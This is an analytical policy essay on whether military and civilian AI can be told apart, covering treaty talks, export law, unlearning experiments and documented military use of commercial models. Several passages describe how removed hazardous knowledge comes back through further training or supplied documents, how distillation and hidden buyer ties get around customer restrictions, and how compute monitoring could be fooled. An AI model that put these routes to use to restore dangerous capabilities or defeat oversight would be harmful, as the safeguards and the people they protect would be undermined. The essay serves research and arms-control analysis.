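The decision to start treaty negotiations fell to the CCW's Review Conference, not the experts. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. They argued that states had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. Support was broad, though the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that were only open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a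 decision.

The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen no longer contained any commitment to binding rules, but it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

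Russia says the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI. It told the United Nations meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans should control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September it had asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified systems. India also wanted to keep deliberating, and noted that states face different security situations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the Russian and American positions to wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

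Russia and the United States resisted a commitment to binding rules, and the difficulty of defining an autonomous weapon was not the main obstacle. Both had joined the consensus on the September report, and the American delegate praised its definition as flexible and clear. But the definition was fairly easy to agree on because nothing yet depends on it. The December draft expressly left room to modify it and to exclude certain types of system, so states could reopen it once it affected their own weapons.

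The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments have already written treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way. A new treaty made outside the CCW wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but it wouldn't bind either country. South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned in September that moving the talks to another forum could deepen the divisions.

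### European laws that exempt the military

The European Union's AI Act also separates military AI from civilian AI, but to exempt it rather than restrict it. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It regulates other AI according to its risks and requires, for example, that developers of high-risk systems document their data and have their products assessed.

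The EU AI Act's treatment of dual-use systems is disputed. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, says in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that the Act doesn't explicitly address them. That is true of its main exclusion, but under its preamble a developer who sells a system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act, although armed forces may still use that system for defence. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify adds that the Act applies to a military system as soon as someone uses it for civilian purposes, even briefly.

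The practical difficulty comes when a military system moves to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that regulators who first see a system then can't fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model. The data may be classified. Gambula replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Meeting these standards may make a system reliable for its military task, but it doesn't necessarily produce the documentation that civilian law requires.

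Besliu gives the example of the Spanish company Indra, which leads a €13.5 million EU-funded project on managing cyber incidents in military networks and also offers a product, IndraMind, for both defence operations and civilian infrastructure. No single EU institution has the authority to track AI from such projects after the funding ends. Some companies supply both armed forces and police, and the Act has separate exemptions for law enforcement.

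The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention similarly excludes matters of national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

These exclusions would make poor models for a ban. The EU exempts only systems with an exclusively military purpose, so most dual-use systems remain under the Act. A ban limited to exclusively military systems would cover very little, because a developer could escape it by finding one civilian customer. Companies trying to avoid a ban would also have a reason to call their products civilian, the opposite of their incentive under the Act.

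In *Piercing the Veil*, Viveros Álvarez argues that governing civilian and military AI separately is no longer tenable. She points out that the UN's scientific panel on AI, established in 2025, may consider only non-military AI. The AI governance guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, refers to "dual-use applications" without defining them. The CCW talks deal only with weapons. An AI system that helps a general plan an offensive could easily fall outside all three.

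Her argument against blanket military exemptions is persuasive, but it does not rule out prohibiting some things. She proposes absolute prohibitions on several, including autonomous weapons without human oversight and AI for mass surveillance. These prohibitions depend on what people do with AI, so they could apply to both soldiers and civilians.

### Export controls

Export rules are more detailed than most treaties because officials have to use them to classify actual products. They usually require a company to get a license from its government before sending a controlled item abroad, rather than banning the export outright, though the government may refuse the license.

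The common standards for export controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that maintains lists of military and dual-use goods. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), AI algorithms, training data and models can fall under these lists as "software" or as "technology", defined as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

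Export controls apply to software that is on a control list or is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The second test resembles the one for blinding lasers. A program that gives a listed missile a particular function might meet it, but the operating system on the engineer's laptop would not.

To be controlled, technology has to be "required", not just useful, for a listed item to reach the performance, characteristics or functions that made the item subject to control. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many other applications that they mostly fail this test, even when a finished model that uses them is controlled.

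Training data may give officials better evidence of whether software was specially designed for a weapon. SIPRI notes that raw data show little about a developer's goals, but that how the data are selected, labelled and structured for a particular task shows more. Many arms producers create or commission their own data sets, which makes the software's purpose easier to judge.

Export rules generally exempt information and software "in the public domain", so a developer who sells a model privately might need a licence, while one who publishes the same model would not. The exemption protects open research, but it depends on how a model is distributed rather than what it can do.

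Some export controls also apply to items that aren't on any list. These "catch-all" controls cover items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them. They also cover items for a military end use, meaning use in or for weapons or armed forces, in a country under a UN arms embargo. An unlisted model could therefore need a licence for sale to the army of an embargoed country but not to an allied army. Individual governments can set stricter rules, but the common standard depends as much on the destination as on whether the use is military or civilian.

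Even a clear export rule is hard to enforce when the export is a file transfer. Authorities may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. States also interpret "specially designed" differently, so a company could get different answers in different countries about whether its product is controlled.

SIPRI suggests that governments specify which end uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. It also suggests adding particularly sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the lists. Governments could adopt the Geneva definition in their export rules even without a treaty.

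### Three items under the rules

The table applies each rule to an image-recognition model that anyone can download, a general language model that a company sells through its own servers, and a drone guidance module. The module is a small computer whose software follows an object in the camera picture and steers the drone towards it. One of the rules is a hypothetical ban, modelled on the laser protocol, that covers AI "specifically designed" to attack without a human choosing the target.

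| Rule | Open image model | General language model | Drone guidance module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban copied from the laser protocol | Clear: legal | Clear: legal | Clear if its documented design includes choosing targets; otherwise disputable |
| Geneva definition | Clear by itself: not a weapon. Unclear if its output reaches one | Clear by itself: not a weapon. Unclear if its output reaches one | Fairly clear once installed in an armed drone: covered if the drone can choose its own targets |
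| EU military exclusion | Clear: a general release is not excluded | Clear: a version sold for both civilian and military use is not excluded | Clear if used only for defence: excluded |
| Export lists | Fairly clear: generally exempt as public | Usually too general to meet the tests; unclear after military adaptation | Clear if made for a listed military drone; unclear if made for civilian drones |
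| Catch-all controls | Hard to apply, because the publisher may not know who downloads it | Clear if the exporter knows of a covered end use | Clear if the exporter knows of a covered end use |

The rules are clear about the open image model mostly because they don't restrict it. This benefits its civilian users, but it also means that an army can download the model without breaking any of these rules. They begin to apply only when someone connects the model to a weapon.

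The rules could separate military from civilian AI at the guidance module, depending on facts outside the chip. A module that follows whatever the operator marks could help a civilian drone film a cyclist. If its maker sells it to film crews, it would probably not count as specially designed for a weapon, even though it could guide an explosive just as well. A version trained on the maker's own collection of tank pictures would be much easier to classify as specially designed for one. If it also picked a tank without being told which one, an armed drone carrying it would meet the Geneva definition.

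The language model is hardest to classify after it has been adapted. A defence ministry might have it summarise intelligence reports, and an officer might use the summaries to choose targets. The Geneva definition would not cover this use, since a human still selects the targets. If software passed the model's output directly to an autonomous weapon, the model might count as one of the components "operating together", even though its developer had changed nothing.

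Tests based on design work best when a military product needs its own development. The specialised data sets that arms producers make are currently some of the best evidence of what a model is for. If general models become good enough at recognising military equipment without extra training, a weapon maker could use one unmodified, and an export official would find no special design in it.

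## Experiments on removing or detecting military capabilities in AI systems

Rules that identify military AI by its special design work only while ordinary models lack the ability in question. Developers have some control over this, because they can filter sensitive knowledge out of the training data, confine it to parts of the network that they later delete, or make a finished model "unlearn" it. Most experiments on these methods concern biology that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, partly because public tests for it exist. Developers could use the same methods on other knowledge, such as artillery.

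### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on a filtered one. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. The filter first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two listed words went to a small AI classifier, which judged whether they concerned dangerous topics. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed words, 8 to 9 percent of the total.

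The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25 percent, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore added versions that are harder to guess. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not measurably decline.

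The effect was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the missing topics, and the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but they expect good training material to be harder to get, since the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That might stop an amateur, but a defence ministry can afford it and already has its own manuals to use as training material.

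A defence ministry might not even need to retrain a filtered model, because the filtered models answered well when the researchers included the summary of a relevant scientific paper with each question. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text largely prevented this. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

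Filtering also depends on sorting documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of the dangerous documents only by flagging more harmless documents than dangerous ones.

Their alternative reserves a small part of each layer of the network for the sensitive topic. Text labelled as sensitive changes only the reserved part. On text labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual, but if it is sensitive, it still tends to change the reserved part most, because related knowledge is already there. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

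Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. Reaching the same general ability took about 6 percent more computing. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to relearn biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

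Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. Their models had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so one training run could produce versions with different combinations of knowledge. To measure what remained after removing a module, they compared each version with an ordinary model trained on everything:

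compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the topic's text equally well ÷ all the training it received

A ratio of 1 means that no knowledge is missing. With complete labels, the modular models closely matched models trained on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, the ratio on removed topics was 0.60 for the modular models and 0.85 for the filtered-data models. The modular approach was clearly better at removing knowledge, but much of it remained.

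The method worked for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as models grew. This trend is encouraging, but leading models are much larger. The attempts to restore the removed knowledge were also mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

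### Unlearning in finished models

Many powerful models already exist, and retraining them from scratch is expensive. Unlearning instead changes the parameters of a finished model. One of the strongest methods, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to minimise:

|h(sensitive) − r|² + α × |h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)|²

Here h is the model's internal state as it processes a text, h₀ is that state before unlearning, and r is a fixed random target. The first term pushes h towards r on sensitive text, so that the model's processing of it becomes meaningless. The second term keeps h close to h₀ on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

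Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine unlearning methods with their own, which moves knowledge into removable parts of an existing model. It applies to networks made of many small "experts", where a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers added eight new experts to each layer, trained the router to send sensitive text there, deleted the new experts, and used a little RMU on what was left. They then gave the models 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, without any life-science material. These are the results for Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters:

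| Version | Biology test before further training | Biology test after | General knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Experts deleted again after further training | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| Experts deleted before further training | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, barely reduced the model's general knowledge. But the model recovered most of its biology knowledge without being retrained on biology, so RMU had evidently hidden the knowledge more than removed it.

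Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8 percent in the third row, where the developer did the further training with the new experts in place. Much of the biology the model regained was stored in those experts and was lost when they were removed. Somebody who downloads the public version doesn't have the experts, so the 63 percent in the fourth row is a better guide to what would happen if they trained it further. That is still an improvement on RMU, but the protection is much less durable than the 42.8 percent suggests.

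The loss of general ability was also concentrated in biology and health. Before further training, Qwen3.5's general score dropped by about five points. Across the three models tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 percent of the general questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop.

### Who gets the complete model

Roland et al. and Jin et al. both want developers to keep a complete version of a model for authorised users and give everyone else a reduced one. This could keep the removed capability from criminals, or from an army that depends on foreign models. It would do little to restrain a state whose own developers supply its armed forces, because those forces would probably be authorised to use the complete version. A state that trains its own models could also skip the removal.

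The AI company Anthropic already sells versions of one model with different restrictions, without removing any capabilities from it. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Claims Journal (2026) reports that they are the same model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. According to The Hacker News (2026), separate AI systems check what users ask Fable 5 and pass requests that look like hacking to a less capable model. The restriction is therefore in the surrounding software, and Anthropic decides which customers it applies to.

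### Facts and general skills

Facts about pathogens come from a fairly small set of documents that a filter can find, but skill at finding flaws in software does not. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was so good at finding these flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this, and the ability followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

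Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and found that, when directed, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics consider OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equally good on a range of cybersecurity tests. If they are right, Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, but that would also be further evidence that hacking skill comes with general progress in AI.

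A developer can't easily filter a skill like this from training data. Someone repairing a program has to read the code, predict how it will handle unexpected input and test that prediction, and an attacker does much the same. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Their explanation is that precise facts appear in only a few documents, which suggests that skills would be hard to filter too, though they did not test skills.

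The experiments on removing cybersecurity knowledge don't contradict this, because a model could do badly on both of the measures they used and still find a flaw in a program. Jin and colleagues lowered Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test from 57.6 to 28.2 percent, about what guessing would score. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the text of research papers.

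While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, ITPro reports. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model similar to its predecessor in cyber capabilities, although it was more capable overall. Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity-focused training out of the later Opus 5, but the model's cyber capabilities improved anyway. In a company test described by Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. But it turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

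That gap matters because, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. It may be, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the missing training. Developers might be able to weaken a model's ability to turn flaws into attacks, the most offensive step, while leaving its ability to find flaws, which defenders need to fix them.

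Military abilities probably include some that depend on specific data and some that draw on general skills. A model needs to have seen pictures of a particular howitzer to recognise it, so filtering those pictures out of the training data might work until someone supplies them to the model. Translating intercepted messages and planning supply routes require skills that civilian customers pay for, and a developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining the product.

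### Adapting a civilian model for soldiers

Adding military knowledge to a model appears to be much easier than keeping it out. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American company EdgeRunner AI adapted gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The company wanted a model that soldiers could run on a laptop without a network connection, since an enemy might destroy the data centre or the link to it.

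Language models did most of the work of preparing the training material. One summarised military documents, another wrote questions and answers from them, and a third discarded or corrected the bad ones. This produced 1.6 million records. The company then compared its model with GPT-5, at the time one of the best general models, on four tests of its own. With both models on their medium setting for reasoning effort, the results were:

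| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | No |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | No |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Yes |

Across the three effort settings, the adapted model was significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The company calls this parity, but three of the tests are small, and a test with 142 questions can easily miss a real difference. The company also wrote or commissioned the tests, keeps them secret, and had another AI model grade the answers. The adapted model lost little general ability, with a significant decline in only one of eighteen comparisons.

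The final version was trained on the records ten times over, but a version trained on them once scored about the same. OpenAI released the original model in August 2025 and the paper appeared that October, so the conversion took about three months at most, including more than 40 full training runs, although document collection may have started earlier. That leaves outsiders little time to notice, compared with the years it can take to develop a missile.

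The effect of the extra training is harder to judge, because the main results don't include the original model's scores on the military tests. GPT-5, a general commercial product, did about as well as a model trained specifically on military documents. This suggests that a good civilian model already has much of this knowledge, in which case converting it for some military tasks would take almost no time.

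Answering questions about military doctrine is also very different from controlling a weapon. A civilian model's safeguards can hinder military use too. FitzGerald and colleagues note that models may refuse requests that look harmful from a civilian but are normal for a soldier. The researchers were preparing tests to measure how often this happens.

### Testing a model for forbidden abilities

If a treaty prohibited certain abilities and let inspectors test a country's models, a high score would show that a model had a prohibited ability, but a low score would not rule it out. For example, Qwen3.5 scored 44 percent on the biology test just after RMU, then 78 percent after some ordinary training. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that their own attempts to recover removed knowledge can show only the least that a determined attacker could achieve.

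The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that experts built a detector that let inspectors distinguish the two by the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers have no comparable instrument for AI yet, though they are trying to identify what each part of a network does.

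### What chips and data centres reveal

Monitoring the hardware avoids the need to interpret the model. Anyone who knows how many chips a data centre has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the largest computation they could have performed. For language models, a common rule of thumb then relates computing to the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this gives about 2 × 10²² operations.

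Monitors could often also infer whether chips are training a model or serving customers. During training, the chips work in step and constantly exchange updates. Serving customers involves many separate requests, and demand rises and falls during the day. These differences affect power consumption, memory use and network traffic.

It is much harder to determine what computing power is used for. Hickey notes that computers allocated to climate modelling could also run simulations for war planning. A neutron detector worked on warheads because they emitted neutrons, but power consumption does not indicate what a model will be used for.

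Cloud companies already record how heavily customers use their chips, for billing and maintenance. It is less certain that outsiders could get reliable measurements from an owner who tried to mislead them, for example by splitting up a training run or disguising it with other work. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model during training, so that inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training and confirm that the declared data produced the model. This would reveal more about the model's purpose than measuring chip use would, but inspectors would need access to the data and the model, which states are likely to consider too intrusive.

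A limit on the size of training runs would miss many conversions of civilian AI to military use, even if size could be measured perfectly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the biology missing from the original training, they used about 300 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the original amount. This took about 17 hours on two chips. A limit low enough to catch a computation of that size would also cover the everyday work of many university laboratories.

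## How armed forces use civilian AI in practice

EdgeRunner AI showed that a small company could adapt an open model for soldiers in about three months, but that does not establish whether armed forces rely on civilian AI in practice. Most of the public evidence on that comes from American contracts, Chinese procurement notices and the wreckage of drones in Ukraine. The contracts and notices show what armed forces wanted to buy but rarely how they used it, and the wreckage mostly shows which hardware they used.

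### Commercial models at the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support.

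The Intercept, an American news outlet, later sued for the contract records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". Tools based on these prototypes now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

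All four contracts provide for the companies to exchange information with the Pentagon as well as deliver a finished product. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, highlights a clause under which the companies forecast the risks of their own future models.

Much of the known everyday use is office work. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon launched the website GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and later added versions of Grok and ChatGPT. OpenAI lists tasks that any large company also needs done, such as summarising policy documents, drafting procurement material and preparing compliance checklists.

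Commercial models are also part of systems much closer to combat. The American company Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and supports targeting decisions. It used Anthropic's models until the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on military use. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, and that the Pentagon's overall transition away from Anthropic was about 90 percent complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster.

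The Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it. Michael had an obvious reason to make the switch sound easy, but if his account is even roughly right, it is good evidence that the Pentagon treats the model as a replaceable commercial part.

### How far the models were changed

The public record contains little about changes to the models. Fortune (2026) reports that the ChatGPT on GenAI.mil keeps its data within its own environment and does not use it for training, both of which are changes to the hosting and surrounding software. It also quotes a Pentagon press release that promises "a familiar commercial experience".

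A bigger change may be that the models refuse fewer requests. One of the contract documents describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. The agreement that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the Pentagon redacted all the text under it.

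The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but not that it got one. Even if it did, the change might be small. The ordinary ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A version that did help could have the same knowledge and differ only in its rule about when to use it.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that under the classified deal it isn't providing models without safeguards, it runs its own safety software, and its engineers with security clearances will stay involved. It also says the models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's computer. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board.

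That argument is reasonable for a small drone that loses its radio link in combat, but weaker for a weapon with a reliable connection or for software on a distant server that assigns targets to a whole fleet. The contract also permits more than OpenAI's summary suggests, because it forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

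The clearest difference between the civilian and military products may be that the military one is harder to use. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate and concerns the unclassified site, but it suggests that military networks can limit a commercial model even when nobody has altered the model.

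Outsiders can miss even fairly ordinary American contracts. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that a $3.5 million deal between OpenAI and U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, attracted almost no notice. Viewing the deal's entry in the government's procurement database required an account.

### Who supplies the Chinese armed forces

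The Chinese government promotes "military-civil fusion", a policy that encourages the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian companies and universities. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined how this works in AI. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 different winners and looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

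Of these 338 organisations, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But the state-owned companies' contracts were much larger, averaging about $747,000 compared with $170,000 for the nontraditional vendors. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

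The researchers counted suppliers, not technologies, so their figure of nearly three-quarters does not mean that this share of Chinese military AI is civilian. Sichuan Tengden, for example, is a nontraditional vendor because it reports no state ownership, but it makes the TB-001, a combat drone that the PLA has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Its founder used to help run a state institute that designs fighter aircraft. State-owned companies can also sell civilian technology. The electronics group CETC, which won the most contracts of any state-owned company, has hundreds of commercial subsidiaries.

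The universities are better evidence of overlap. Of the 51 that won at least two contracts, 14 were rated medium or low risk in an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence links, and another eight were not in it. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts. One was for software that helps uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings, which delivery robots also need to do.

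McFaul and colleagues acknowledge limits to their data. The notices exclude classified contracts, so they may not be representative. Company ownership in China is often opaque, and some of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal ties to the state. The "AI-related" category is also broad and includes virtual reality and logistics systems. The 2,090 notices that state a price total $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's total military spending run to several hundred billion dollars a year.

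A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 public PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Some were explicit, including requests for systems to find American ships and submarines and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The researchers think the PLA published so much detail to reach commercial companies that had not worked with it before.

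Those deadlines suggest that conversion can be quick, although a prototype after six months is not a working weapon. The researchers found no requests for major weapon systems. They don't count requests by type of technology, because many are too vague or involve several types. Readers can't easily check the quotations, since the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

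### Open models and borrowed answers

Some Chinese military tenders specify a civilian model by name. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases powerful language models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival from Alibaba. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a military unit's request for a practice network for cyber operations that could work with DeepSeek and other large models, with features including "intelligent attack".

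The tenders show that the PLA wanted the same downloadable models that civilians use, but not that anyone delivered the systems or that they worked. They are therefore stronger evidence about separability than about military strength. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters could not verify every tender found by researchers at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, considers it likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence, but bases this on the claims of a Chinese defence contractor, which may have been advertising.

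The PLA can also benefit from models it can't download, through distillation. A developer collects a strong model's answers and uses them to train a smaller one, which then runs on local computers without contacting the original. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had distilled models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

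Researchers from a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to work with military computer code, then built their own model that could run inside military networks. Others distilled models to help drones analyse video, navigate and recognise targets, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові тренують свої системи оборони на американських моделях ШІ* (2026). Papers and patents are evidence of research but don't show that these systems were deployed. Still, distillation makes it harder to restrict a model to approved customers, because the developer can't control who uses its answers to train another model.

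Restricting chips by customer has similar difficulties. The Wire China describes an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military tenders, which found that PLA units and academies asked for specific AI chips 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of these requests were for two Nvidia chips that American export rules now restrict. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months while obscuring their ties to military and intelligence bodies. The number of chips is small, but the hidden ties show why a seller may not know whether a buyer is civilian.

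### Commercial parts in battlefield drones

In Ukraine, both sides use weapons every day that contain civilian technology. A small attack drone sends camera images to its pilot by radio. Jamming often breaks that link near the target, and a commercial processor on board can then take over. In a simple version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen before losing contact. Vision software then keeps the vehicle in view and steers the drone towards it, much as the Hannes arm tracks an object.

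The Nvidia computer in Russia's V2U is one such processor. Russia's Lancet, an older loitering munition, also depends on foreign components. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes the Lancet's advanced targeting to Western parts. It also cites a 2025 report in the trade publication Army Recognition that Russia launched more than 2,800 Lancets at Ukrainian artillery, with a hit rate of 77.7 percent.

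That hit rate does not separate the AI's contribution from the human operators'. Similarly, a processor recovered from the wreckage shows that the drone could have run vision software, but not which software it ran or whether a person had picked the target. The same parts could therefore come from a drone that a ban on autonomous weapons would allow.

### The parts that remain military

Armed forces still need some things that civilian products don't supply, such as labelled military data. Few civilian companies collect data on American submarines, for example. The data also have to suit the place where the armed forces expect to fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that the error could be hard to notice in advance.

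Commercial models also need secure networks. Before ChatGPT could run on GenAI.mil, it had to pass checks by two agencies, according to a former official cited in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). One agency builds the protected environment, and the other looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

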